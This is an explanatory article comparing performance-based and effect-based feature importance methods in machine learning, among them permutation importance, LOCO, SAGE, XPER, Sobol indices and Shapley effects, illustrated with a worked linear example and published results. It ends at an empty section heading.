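# Performance-based and effect-based feature importance: what each measures and why they can disagree

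## Two ways to score a feature

Feature importance scores describe how much each input variable matters to a machine-learning model. Analysts compute them because many accurate models are too complicated to read directly, and a ranked list of inputs is a simpler substitute. The term covers two different quantities. Performance-based importance is how much predictive performance a model loses when someone disturbs or removes an input. Effect-based importance is how much the model's output changes in response, whether or not the change makes the predictions worse. The two can rank the same model's inputs differently, even with unlimited data and no calculation errors.

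### Models, labels and losses

Here, a model is a function that takes several facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a well-known set of bicycle-rental records as its example. Each case is a day, the features include temperature, humidity and season, and the model predicts how many bicycles people will rent that day. The true count is the label.

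A loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, with larger values for worse predictions. The usual loss for numerical labels is the squared error, (label − prediction)². The expected loss, which many papers call the risk, is the average loss over the population of possible cases. The residual is the signed difference, label − prediction.

A learning algorithm builds the model from training data, a set of labelled cases, by adjusting the function until its loss on those cases is low. Test data are labelled cases not used in training. They are kept separate because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, and its loss on those data then understates its loss on new cases.

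### One shuffled column, two comparisons

A fitted model normally needs a value for every feature, so an analyst cannot simply leave one out. A common alternative, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that combine many decision trees), is to shuffle the feature's values. The analyst runs the model on a table of cases and keeps the predictions. She then randomly reassigns the values in one feature's column among the cases, leaving the other columns and the labels unchanged. Finally, she runs the same model, without retraining it, on the altered table to get a second set of predictions.

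In the bicycle data, a January day might now have a July day's temperature but keep its own humidity and season. The column still holds the same values, but they are no longer matched with the label and other features from their original rows.

Every case now has three numbers: its label y, the old prediction f and the new prediction f′. Comparing the new predictions with the labels, and subtracting the loss the model had anyway, gives permutation importance, the best-known performance-based score:

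rise in loss = average of (y − f′)² − average of (y − f)²

Comparing the new predictions with the old ones gives an effect-based score:

movement = average of (f′ − f)²

Replacing the labels in the upper formula with the original predictions gives the lower formula, because the term after the minus sign becomes zero. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) work out this relationship for removal methods in general in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*. Their scheme covers 26 explanation methods and treats how a feature is removed and which model behaviour is studied as separate choices. The behaviours they list include the loss over a dataset, measured against either the labels or the full model's own output. Shuffling can therefore be used with either score.

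In Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, the user supplies the function whose value the permutation routine compares before and after the shuffle. That function can compute an error from the labels or return the model's outputs, though the manual page, *Feature Permutation*, warns that the latter "may or may not provide a meaningful attribution". With raw outputs, the changes can cancel. If the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the signed changes average exactly zero over the table, because the shuffled column contains the same values as before. Squaring the changes before averaging, as in the formula above, avoids this.

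The drop in performance after a single shuffle also depends partly on chance, so *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes shuffling each column several times and averaging the drops. Its example is a linear model of diabetes data with an R² of 0.356 on held-out cases (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the mean). Over 30 shuffles, R² fell by an average of 0.176 for body-mass index and 0.088 for blood pressure. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) removes this randomness by averaging the loss over every pairing of one case's value for the feature with another case's label and remaining features.

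*Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, recommends independent test data for any performance-based method, because such methods rely on an estimate of how well the model generalises. For effect-based methods, which only examine predictions, the chapter describes the difference between training and test data as less pronounced.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three features, x1, x2 and x3, independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The truth is

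Y = x1 + 3·x2 + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of the features. The fitted model is

f = 2·x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3

This model is bad in three ways. It gives x1 twice the weight it should, gives x2 a third of the weight it should, and uses x3, a noise feature that carries no information about the label. The numbers are exaggerated for clarity, but the last fault is familiar. SLDS LMU's *Introduction to loss-based feature importance*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, notes that overfitted models may use many noise features.

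In a single case with x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 and no noise, the label is 4, the prediction is 3, and the squared error is 1. If shuffling replaces x1 with −1, the prediction drops to −1, the squared error rises by 24 to 25, and the squared movement is 16. If shuffling replaces x1 with 1.5 instead, the prediction becomes 4, the squared error falls by 1 to 0, and the squared movement is 1. An improvement like this lowers the feature's performance-based score but raises its effect-based score.

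Averaging over all cases takes only one rule. When independent quantities each have mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of a weighted sum of them is the sum of the squared weights. Before any shuffling the residual is

Y − f = −x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5·x3 + noise

so the expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 2.25 = 7.25, plus the variance of the noise. The noise variance is the same before and after every shuffle and drops out of the subtraction, so the sums below omit it. A prime marks a shuffled value, which in a large table is practically independent of the value it replaces.

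**Shuffling x1** leaves the old x1 in the label but puts 2·x1′ in the prediction, so the residual becomes x1 − 2·x1′ + 2·x2 − 1.5·x3 + noise. Its average square is 1 + 4 + 4 + 2.25 = 11.25, which is 4 more than before the shuffle. The prediction changes by 2·(x1′ − x1), which has an average square of 4 + 4 = 8.

**Shuffling x2** changes the residual to −x1 + 3·x2 − x2′ − 1.5·x3 + noise, and its average square rises by 6 to 1 + 9 + 1 + 2.25 = 13.25. The prediction changes by x2′ − x2, which has an average square of 1 + 1 = 2.

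Shuffling x3 changes the residual to −x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5·x3′ + noise. Its average square is still 7.25, because shuffling replaces one irrelevant value with another, so the rise in error is 0. But the prediction changes by 1.5·(x3′ − x3), which has an average square of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

| Feature | Weight in the truth | Weight in the model | Rise in expected squared error | Mean squared movement of the prediction |
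|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| x2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The features rank x2, x1, x3 by lost performance and x1, x3, x2 by movement, so x2 is the most important feature on the first score and the least important on the second. Because the scores are exact expected values, more data would not remove the disagreement.

The movement column depends only on the model's weights, while the rise also depends on the true weights. The model uses x2 only a little, but that use helps accuracy a lot because the label depends on x2 so strongly. The model relies heavily on x1, more than the true weights justify, so scrambling x1 reduces accuracy less than the size of the movement would suggest. A general formula relates the two columns through the model's residuals.

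Some authors report the rise as a ratio. Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after switching by the loss before, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles. If the noise in the example has variance 1, the ratios are 12.25/8.25, or about 1.48, for x1, about 1.73 for x2 and exactly 1 for x3. The ratio ranks a model's features in the same order as the rise does, because the denominator is the same for every feature.

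### Names in use

There is no agreed vocabulary. Ewald and colleagues define "feature importance" in terms of prediction performance, and mention scores that use only the prediction function, "without considering the ground truth", as a separate branch. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) uses the same narrow definition. The Munich slides use it too, with a note that other notions exist in the literature. In *xplainfi*, a paper on an R package, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) state the restriction once, as "global, loss-based", and after that write just "feature importance".

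In their chapter, Dandl and colleagues define feature importance more broadly, as any method that gives each feature a single score for some quantity of interest, such as model performance. Giuseppe Casalicchio and Marvin Wright co-wrote both this chapter and the guide by Ewald and colleagues, which uses the narrower definition, so readers cannot tell which meaning is intended from an author's name. The chapter's labels, "performance-based" and "prediction-based", match the distinction between performance-based and effect-based scores.

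Other papers draw nearly the same distinction under different names. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines "sensitivity" as the variance of the model's prediction when only a chosen set of features is available to it, and "risk" as the expected loss in the same situation. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes "functional" from "risk-based" relevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the prediction for any input. It is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if the best model in some class does equally well without it. In the worked example, x3 is functionally relevant because it has a weight of 1.5, but irrelevant in the risk-based sense because the best linear model would give it no weight. Unlike this risk-based definition, which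 concerns the best achievable model, permutation importance concerns the model the analyst has. scikit-learn's documentation therefore warns that a feature that scores low for a bad model could be very important for a good one.

Single words can mislead as well. Fisher and colleagues prefer "model reliance" to "importance", to make clear that they mean how much a model depends on a variable for its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick use "influence" for the effect of inputs on a system's outputs, which is an effect-based idea. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) uses "impact" differently, for the effect of a feature on the real business or medical outcome, with no model in between. In the Munich slides, a "feature effect" is how the prediction changes as the feature changes, which takes one plot per feature to show.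 An effect-based score condenses that kind of information into one number.

### Whole models and single predictions

All the scores so far are global, giving each feature one number that describes the model's behaviour across a population. A local explanation concerns a single prediction. In an example from Dandl and colleagues, a model gives a loan applicant named Charlie a 60% probability of being a good credit risk. The local explanation attributes about −0.10 to the lack of a checking account and −0.03 to the loan's 12-month duration. These values are signed and apply only to Charlie.

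In the worked example, x1 has the largest effect-based score for the model as a whole, but it can contribute nothing to an individual prediction. Its contribution relative to the average prediction is 2·x1, which is 3 for a case with x1 = 1.5 and 0 for a case with x1 = 0.

Local scores, which measure a feature's importance for a single case, can also be based on either performance or effect. Covert and colleagues list some methods that track the prediction for a case and others that track the loss, which requires the case's label. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) observes that many global scores are averages of local ones. SAGE, which applies Shapley values (average contributions over all orders of adding the features) to a model's performance, is the mean of local scores for the loss. Averaging the absolute values of local contributions to the predictions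 gives an effect-based score instead.

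## The case for measuring lost performance

A predictive model is meant to predict well, so the performance-based view measures a feature's importance by how much worse the predictions get without it. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines important features as those whose absence degrades the model's performance.

Fisher and colleagues suggest using such scores, for example, to find the variables that an organisation must measure precisely or the situations that could make a model fail. The scores are also useful when analysts do not trust the form of their model. A coefficient in a linear model is hard to interpret if the true relationship is not linear, but the model's prediction errors can still be measured. To address this problem, Lei and colleagues define importance directly in terms of prediction in *Distribution-Free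 Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016).

### Shuffling, switching and refitting

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the shuffling method as a first step toward understanding the "black box" of a forest. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the training cases. The cases left out of that sample, called "out-of-bag" cases, serve as test data for the tree, so no separate test set is needed. A feature's score is the rise in loss when its values are shuffled among these cases. Any loss L can replace the squared error.

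The 2001 version computes the loss for the whole forest, according to *The HPFOREST Procedure*, SAS's manual page for a commercial implementation. Fisher and colleagues describe a version that scores each tree on its own held-out cases and then combines the scores.

Fisher and colleagues carried the idea over to any fixed model. For a feature j, their ratio is

model reliance on j = loss after switching / original loss

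Trying every pair of cases takes too long on large datasets, so they offer a faster estimate that splits the data in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. They also prove an error bound that holds for all models in a sufficiently restricted class at once. With enough data and a simple enough class, an analyst can therefore train a model and score it on the same cases, although separate test data are still safer for flexible models.

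A ratio below 1 means that scrambling the feature lowers the model's error. Suppose Y = x1 + noise, where x1 and the noise each have variance 1, and the model is f = −x1, which has the wrong sign. The residual is 2·x1 + noise, with an average square of 5. After switching, the residual is x1 + x1′ + noise, with an average square of 3, so the ratio is 0.6. A model that ignored x1 would have an error of 2 and a ratio of 1. Fisher and colleagues show that when a model has a ratio below 1, there is often another model in the class that does at least as well and has a ratio of 1.

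Their larger concern is that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on different features. They compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in a class whose expected loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. If even the highest value is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss in predictive performance. If even the lowest is high, every well-performing model in the class relies heavily on it. They applied this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Since they could not inspect COMPAS, they studied models that predict its scores from public records in Broward County, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. That conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on those variables as much as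 COMPAS does.

Lei and colleagues remove the feature in a more literal way. They train the model again without it and record how much the prediction error on new cases increases. They call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the formula for a general loss:

importance of j = E[L(Y, model refitted without j)] − E[L(Y, full model)]

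where E is the average over the population. To estimate it, the analyst fits both models on one set of cases and compares their losses on another. With squared error, dividing by the variance of the label turns the score into the drop in R², which is why *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) describes LOCO as an extension of the classical R² to models of any form.

### One model's performance and the best achievable

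Shuffling and refitting can give quite different numbers. In the worked example, the true relationship was Y = x1 + 3·x2 + noise, and the fitted model was f = 2·x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3. Shuffling x1, x2 and x3 in turn raised that model's squared error by 4, 6 and 0. An algorithm that always finds the best linear model would find the true weights 1, 3 and 0 when given all three features. Refitting without x1 would raise its squared error by 1, without x2 by 9, and without x3 by 0.

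The shuffling scores describe the flawed model, while the refitting scores describe what the features can contribute to a good one. Fisher and colleagues point out that refitting compares two models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the same algorithm produces both models. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, distinguishes a feature's importance in the true population model, its importance or replaceability within a class of models, and the reliance of one fitted model on it. He assigns LOCO to the class of models and shuffling to the single fitted model.

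Covert and colleagues write the same distinction as two functions of a set S of features. The "universal" predictive power of S is the fall in expected loss, relative to the best constant prediction, that the best possible model could achieve with S alone:

v(S) = lowest loss of any constant − lowest loss of any model using S

The "model-based" predictive power, v_f(S), is how much a given model f reduces the loss when it has only the features in S. In the worked example, always predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 10 plus the noise variance. The best model reduces this to the noise variance alone, a reduction of 10. The fitted model reduces it only to 7.25 plus the noise variance, so its predictive power is 2.75. An engineer checking a deployed system would divide up the 2.75, while a scientist studying the outcome would divide up the 10.

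A practitioner who overlooks this will think the methods contradict each other. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an article from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), gives the example of a doctor who finds that one method ranks cholesterol as the most important marker and the other ranks blood pressure first. According to the article, the results differ because the methods measure different relationships between a marker and the disease. Correlation between features adds to the differences, because a retrained model can make up for a missing feature by using others correlated with it.

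### The Shapley value

Removing one feature from a full model is one possible comparison. Another is to start with no features and add one. Suppose the squared error is 20 with no features, 14 with income only, 16 with age only, and 12 with both. Adding income alone reduces the error by 6 and adding age alone reduces it by 4, for a total of 10, although the two together reduce it by only 8. Removing income from the full model increases the error by 4 and removing age increases it by 2, for a total of 6.

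The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the profits of a group among its members, averages over the orders in which the features could arrive:

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 6 | 2 |
| Age, then income | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The averages add up to 8, the full improvement. Averaging also handles features that are useful only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. One coin alone doesn't help predict the label, so testing features one at a time gives each coin a score of zero. Removing either coin from the pair eliminates all the predictive power, so scoring by removal gives each coin the full amount. The Shapley value gives each coin half.

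For d features the formula is

φ_j = (1/d) · Σ_S [v(S with j) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the only division rule with a certain list of properties. The credits add up to the total, features that always contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never contributes gets none, a feature that contributes more in one game than in another never gets less credit there, and the credits for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the credits.

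### How SAGE works

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides up the model-based predictive power v_f in this way. It needs a prediction for every set of features S, although the model was trained to use all the features. SAGE therefore uses a restricted model, which fixes the features in S at their known values and averages the full model's predictions over the values that the missing features could take. If those values are plausible given the known features, the restricted model is, on average, the closest possible stand-in for the full model. Covert and colleagues give this as a reason for the choice, since a worse stand-in would exaggerate the performance lost by removing features.

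The performance of S is then the loss of the model's average prediction minus the loss of the restricted model. The Shapley formula combines these performances into one score per feature. With 20 features there are already more than a million sets, so the algorithm estimates the scores by sampling:

1. Draw a labelled case and a random order of the features. Start from the model's average prediction and its loss for this case.
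2. Reveal the case's first feature. Fill in the other features from other rows of the data many times over, average the predictions, and compute the new loss.
3. Credit the fall in loss (or debit the rise) to the feature just revealed, then reveal the next one, until all are known.
4. Repeat with new cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so the algorithm can attach confidence intervals and stop when, for example, the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. As a shortcut, Step 2 draws the missing values independently of the known ones, which departs from the definition when features are correlated.

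In the worked example the features are independent, so the shortcut causes no problems, and we can calculate the scores by hand. Removing a feature replaces its term in the prediction with the term's mean, 0. For x1, this changes the relevant part of the residual from −x1 to +x1. The size of the error stays the same, so the score is 0. For x2, the average squared error rises from 4 to 9, so the score is 5. For x3, the term only added error, so removing it lowers the average squared error by 2.25 and the score is −2.25. The scores add up to 2.75, as they should.

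### The SAGE experiments

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, bicycle rentals, German credit records, breast-cancer subtypes with 50 genes as features, and MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. If a method's scores measure predictive power, the sum of the scores for a set of features should indicate how well a model can perform with that set. The researchers drew 5,000 random feature sets per dataset (1,500 for MNIST), trained a new model on each, and correlated the summed scores with the new models' performance.

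| Dataset | Shuffling | Refitting without one feature | Models with one feature | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.9918 | 0.9779 | 0.9666 | 0.9937 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 | 0.9815 |
| German credit | 0.9571 | 0.2621 | 0.9542 | 0.9565 |
| Breast cancer | 0.8581 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 | 0.8611 |
| MNIST | 0.4855 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 | 0.4868 |

SAGE came first on three datasets and a close second on the others. But its lead over plain shuffling was never more than 0.003, and it was slightly behind shuffling on the credit data. The failure of refitting is more striking. With hundreds of pixels, removing any single one hardly affects a retrained network's performance, so the differences in loss are mostly noise. No method in the table predicts the performance of pixel sets well.

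The comparison included no effect-based scores, and its criterion was itself predictive performance. It therefore helps in choosing among performance-based scores but gives no reason to prefer them to effect-based scores.

A further test on MNIST, with models retrained on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels, showed a clearer difference. SAGE was best at finding useful pixels, and the one-feature models were best at finding useless ones.

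Another experiment shows what labels can add in practice. Covert and colleagues damaged one feature at a time in test copies of the bank data. In one copy they moved every month forward by one, and in two others they converted the length of the call from minutes to seconds or to hours. The model's accuracy fell each time. From that alone, an engineer would know that something was wrong, but not which column to check. Comparing SAGE scores between the damaged copy and clean validation data located the fault. When the months were shifted, for example, the score for month dropped far below its usual value.

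### Splitting other metrics: XPER

SAGE divides a loss, but banks and their supervisors often judge a credit model by its AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, and it is 0.5 for random guessing. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) introduces XPER, which applies the Shapley value to the AUC, R² or any other metric that can be written as an average over individual cases. In one simulation with three features, where the third had no influence on the outcome, the split was

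0.7775 (AUC) = 0.4984 (benchmark) + 0.1716 + 0.1098 − 0.0023

The main application used 7,440 car loans from an international bank, sampled so that 20% ended in default. A boosted-tree model with ten features reached an AUC of 0.7521 on test data. XPER attributed about 40% of the gain over 0.5 to the loan amount and another 18% to the borrower's job tenure, but almost none to the down payment. Mean absolute SHAP, an effect-based score that averages the sizes of the features' contributions to individual predictions, gave the loan amount only 28% and the car's price more than twice its XPER share. The car's price changed the predicted risks considerably but did less to separate defaulters from other borrowers. Shuffling gave job tenure half as much weight as XPER did, and gave age and home ownership almost none.

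XPER can also score individual borrowers. The researchers split borrowers into two groups, each with similar scores, and trained a separate model for each group. The test AUC rose to 0.912, and the share of defaulters detected rose from 24% to 64%, whereas grouping borrowers by their features left the AUC at 0.744. But an individual XPER score depends on whether the borrower defaulted, which a lender does not know about a new applicant. A lender can get this improvement only if it can assign applicants to the right group without that information.

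Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, in *Appendices to "Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance"*, explain how XPER differs from SAGE. SAGE averages the predictions over the missing features and then computes the loss. XPER computes the metric for each filled-in prediction and averages afterwards. SAGE's starting point is therefore a model that predicts the same value for everyone, and XPER's is the existing model applied to data in which the features have nothing to do with the label. For a linear model with independent features, XPER's contribution to the squared error is twice the feature's weight times its covariance with the label, which in the worked example gives the same numbers as shuffling:

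| Feature | Shuffling | Refitting | SAGE | XPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| x2 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |

All four scores measure lost performance and rank x2 first, but they disagree about x1. The model gives x1 twice the right weight, which is exactly as harmful as giving it none, so its SAGE score is zero. Shuffling and XPER give x1 a positive score because they compare the model's performance with its performance when fed wrong values of x1, which is even worse.

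Hué and colleagues consider their starting point more meaningful because it is the familiar 0.5 for the AUC. It is less convenient for R². In one of their simulations, an R² of 0.5544 splits into a benchmark of −0.4761 and feature contributions of 0.0948 and 0.9357, which add up to more than the whole variance of the label. SAGE's starting point seems easier to defend when the goal is to measure what the features add to a constant guess.

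### Stability and cost

Shuffling takes little computation because it needs no retraining, but averaging out its randomness is slow. Dorador notes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of shuffles, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. He proposes using a single fixed rearrangement instead, which ranks the feature's values and moves each one halfway round the ranking. This removes the randomness, and it gives a smaller total error than repeated shuffling if any bias it adds is small enough compared with the standard error it removes.

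The bias can be substantial. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fixed rearrangement changes every value by 0.5, so the mean squared change is 0.25, compared with about 0.17 for random shuffling. Dorador rescales the scores to sum to one, which cancels any inflation that all features share. His score compares new predictions with old ones and doesn't use the labels, so his tests in nearly 200 scenarios support using the rearrangement for effect-based scoring. The condition on bias and variance also applies to a loss-based score.

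Shapley-based scores take much more computation. Hué and colleagues count 5,120 feature sets to evaluate for 10 features and 10,485,760 for 20. In their simulations, sampling about 2,000 sets kept the computation under five minutes, with an average error of around 4.5%. Evaluating half of all sets took more than 100 minutes with 15 features.

More computing does not help if the model itself is poor. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, study how far refitting and SAGE scores fall from the values that the best possible model would give. For flexible models such as neural networks, they find that the main source of error is excess risk, the gap between the trained model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss. For refitting, the error is approximately

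(excess risk of the model without j) − (excess risk of the full model)

plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. A common remedy for unstable scores is to train several models and average their scores. This leaves the excess risk of each model where it was. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions and scoring the combined model, which has a lower excess risk. In their analysis of refitting with squared error, combining B models whose outputs have correlation ρ multiplies the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut it to 55%.

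Their experiments agree with the theory. On three standard simulated problems with 20 features each, scoring the combined model gave smaller errors and picked out the relevant features more reliably. Another experiment used blood proteins to predict body-mass index in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Combining ten models gave an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. The scores from refitting the combined model highlighted two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, while the error bars on the averaged individual scores largely overlapped zero.

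For shuffling, the choice between the two strategies made little difference, because both terms in the subtraction come from the same model and most of its excess risk cancels. The advice is for people who want to use a model to learn about the world. Someone auditing a deployed model has to score that model, even if a combined model would perform better.

### Dependence on the metric

A critic can reply that "worse" has no single meaning. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.95 probability of having a disease, all of them do have it, and without a certain blood test the model would give them 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5 the model classifies every patient correctly either way. The blood test's importance for these patients then depends on the metric:

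| Metric | With the test | Without it | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Squared error of the probability | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.06 |
| Log loss, −ln(probability of the true class) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

According to SAS's manual page, Breiman first used misclassification as the loss, but he and Adele Cutler retracted this in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. In the example, the margin drops from 0.90 to 0.50, reflecting a loss of confidence that accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not detect.

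The car-loan model shows the same thing on real data. Its test accuracy was 79.53%, slightly below the 80% a lender would get by predicting that nobody defaults. The ten features add no accuracy over that rule, but they raise the AUC from 0.5 to 0.7521.

Defenders of the performance-based view can accept all of this. If a clinic uses the probability only to treat everyone above 0.5, then the blood test makes no difference to these patients' treatment, and a score of zero is correct. If doctors also use the probability to decide how urgently to act, log loss or squared error is a better metric. Hué and colleagues present the freedom to choose a metric as an advantage of XPER, which can divide a profit-and-loss figure as readily as an AUC. Effect-based scores also involve a choice, since the blood test in the example changes the predicted probability by 0.20 but doesn't change the predicted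 class.

The reply works only when someone knows what the predictions are for. If an analyst accepts a software package's default metric, the feature ranking depends on a metric that nobody chose for that purpose. For classifiers, the default is often accuracy, which is the metric most likely to miss a change in confidence.

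## The case for measuring movement in the output

Effect-based importance is meant to explain how the model behaves, whether or not its predictions are right. This approach is well established in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's output depends on uncertain inputs.

Suppose an engineer has a program that calculates how high a river will rise, given the rainfall, the wetness of the soil and the roughness of the riverbed. She doesn't know next winter's values, so she draws thousands of plausible combinations and runs the program on each. The calculated heights differ by several metres, and she wants to know which input causes most of the spread. The winters are hypothetical, so she has no measured heights to use as labels. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, describes the aim as measuring how much each variable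 matters "for the variability of a quantity of interest".

A trained model is also a function with varying inputs, so the same tools apply to it. Its behaviour also matters to the people its predictions affect. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, discuss a bank whose lending model uses a credit score, often produced by another company's model. They note that explanations are mandatory in finance and that opaque scores can hide discrimination. If a feature causes the bank to turn an applicant down, it matters to the applicant whether or not it makes the bank's predictions more accurate.

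The model in the worked example is f = 2·x1 + x2 + 1.5·x3, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x3 is noise. Suppose the features are also normally distributed and a bank approves everyone with a positive f. Shuffling x3 leaves the expected error unchanged, but it reverses about 26% of the decisions.

### Sobol indices

The standard scores in sensitivity analysis are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They divide up the variance of the output. For now, assume that the features are independent. Any model with a finite output variance is then a sum of simpler terms:

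f = constant + one term per feature + one term per pair of features + …

A feature's own term is its average effect when it changes alone. The term for a pair is whatever the two features do together beyond their separate effects, and larger groups work the same way. Because the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of f. Each feature has two indices:

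first-order index of j = variance of j's own term / variance of f

total index of j = summed variances of all terms that involve j / variance of f

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the value of feature j. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew the values of all the other features. Owen and Prieur (2016) write in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that a large first-order index means a variable is important and a small total index means it is unimportant.

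In the worked example, the model's terms 2·x1, x2 and 1.5·x3 have variances 4, 1 and 2.25, which add up to 7.25. The first-order indices are therefore 55% for x1, 14% for x2 and 31% for x3. The total indices are the same because the model has no interactions.

Shuffling moved this model's predictions by a mean square of 8, 2 and 4.5, exactly twice those variances. This is no accident. With the other features held fixed, the old and new predictions are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. So for any model with independent features,

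mean squared movement after shuffling j = 2 · (total index of j) · (variance of f)

Shuffling a feature's column and measuring how much the model's output changes therefore estimates that feature's total Sobol index, up to a constant that is the same for every feature.

The two indices differ when features interact. In g = 2·x1 + x1·x2, with the same kind of features, the first term has variance 4 and the product has variance 1, for a total of 5. The first-order index of x1 is 4/5, or 80%, and its total index is 100%, because every term involves it. The first-order index of x2 is 0, and its total index is 20%.

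Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar gap in a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income by itself had almost no effect on the output's variance, but it had a strong effect once they included its interactions, particularly those with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at first-order effects might have dropped median income.

A standard sampling scheme estimates both indices for d features with N·(d + 2) runs of the model, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands. For three features and N = 1,000, this is 5,000 runs, which most trained models finish quickly but which can take too long on a slow simulator. Engineers therefore often train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator, and then analyse the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) surveys this practice and covers both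 Sobol indices and explanation methods from machine learning.

### Shapley effects

Neither index divides the variance neatly when features interact. In the model g, the first-order indices add up to 80% and leave out the interaction, while the total indices add up to 120% because they count it twice. The statistician Art Owen proposed in 2014 to divide the variance with the Shapley value instead. The value of a set S of features is the variance it explains:

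v(S) = variance of E[f | features in S]

The quantity inside is the best prediction of the model's output given only the features in S. For g, x1 explains 4 units of variance if it comes first, and x2 then adds 1. If x2 comes first, it explains none, and x1 then adds 5. The averages over the two orders are 4.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, or 90% and 10% of the variance.

Owen proved that when features are independent, each interaction term's variance is split equally among the features in it, so a feature's score always lies between its first-order and total indices. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, published in 2016, named these scores "Shapley effects". It also showed by experiment that the first-order and total indices, even used together, can fail to measure sensitivity correctly when features interact or depend on one another.

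According to Goda, Shapley effects have become popular mainly because they add up to the overall variance. Owen and Prieur point out that the scores are also never negative, because knowing another feature can't reduce the variance explained. They add that the scores stay the same under any invertible transformation of an input, so it makes no difference whether income is in dollars or on a logarithmic scale.

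In the worked example, the Shapley effects are 4, 1 and 2.25, equal to the variances of the three terms. SAGE uses the same averaging rule but gives 0, 5 and −2.25, because it splits the model's reduction in squared error (2.75) among the features, whereas Shapley effects split the variance of the model's output (7.25).

The Shapley value can be used for both performance-based and effect-based importance. Owen and Prieur note that statisticians had long used it to divide the R² of a linear regression among its variables. This method is called LMG after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who published it in 1980. It is performance-based because R² compares predictions with labels.

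As with SAGE, evaluating every set of features becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Goda offers a simple sampling algorithm that estimates all the effects at once when the inputs are independent. For Gaussian processes that represent each interaction as a separate term, *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) derives an exact formula that avoids going through every set. It calls first-order Sobol indices inappropriate for such models because the indices leave out the interactions that the models represent.

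### From single predictions to mean absolute SHAP

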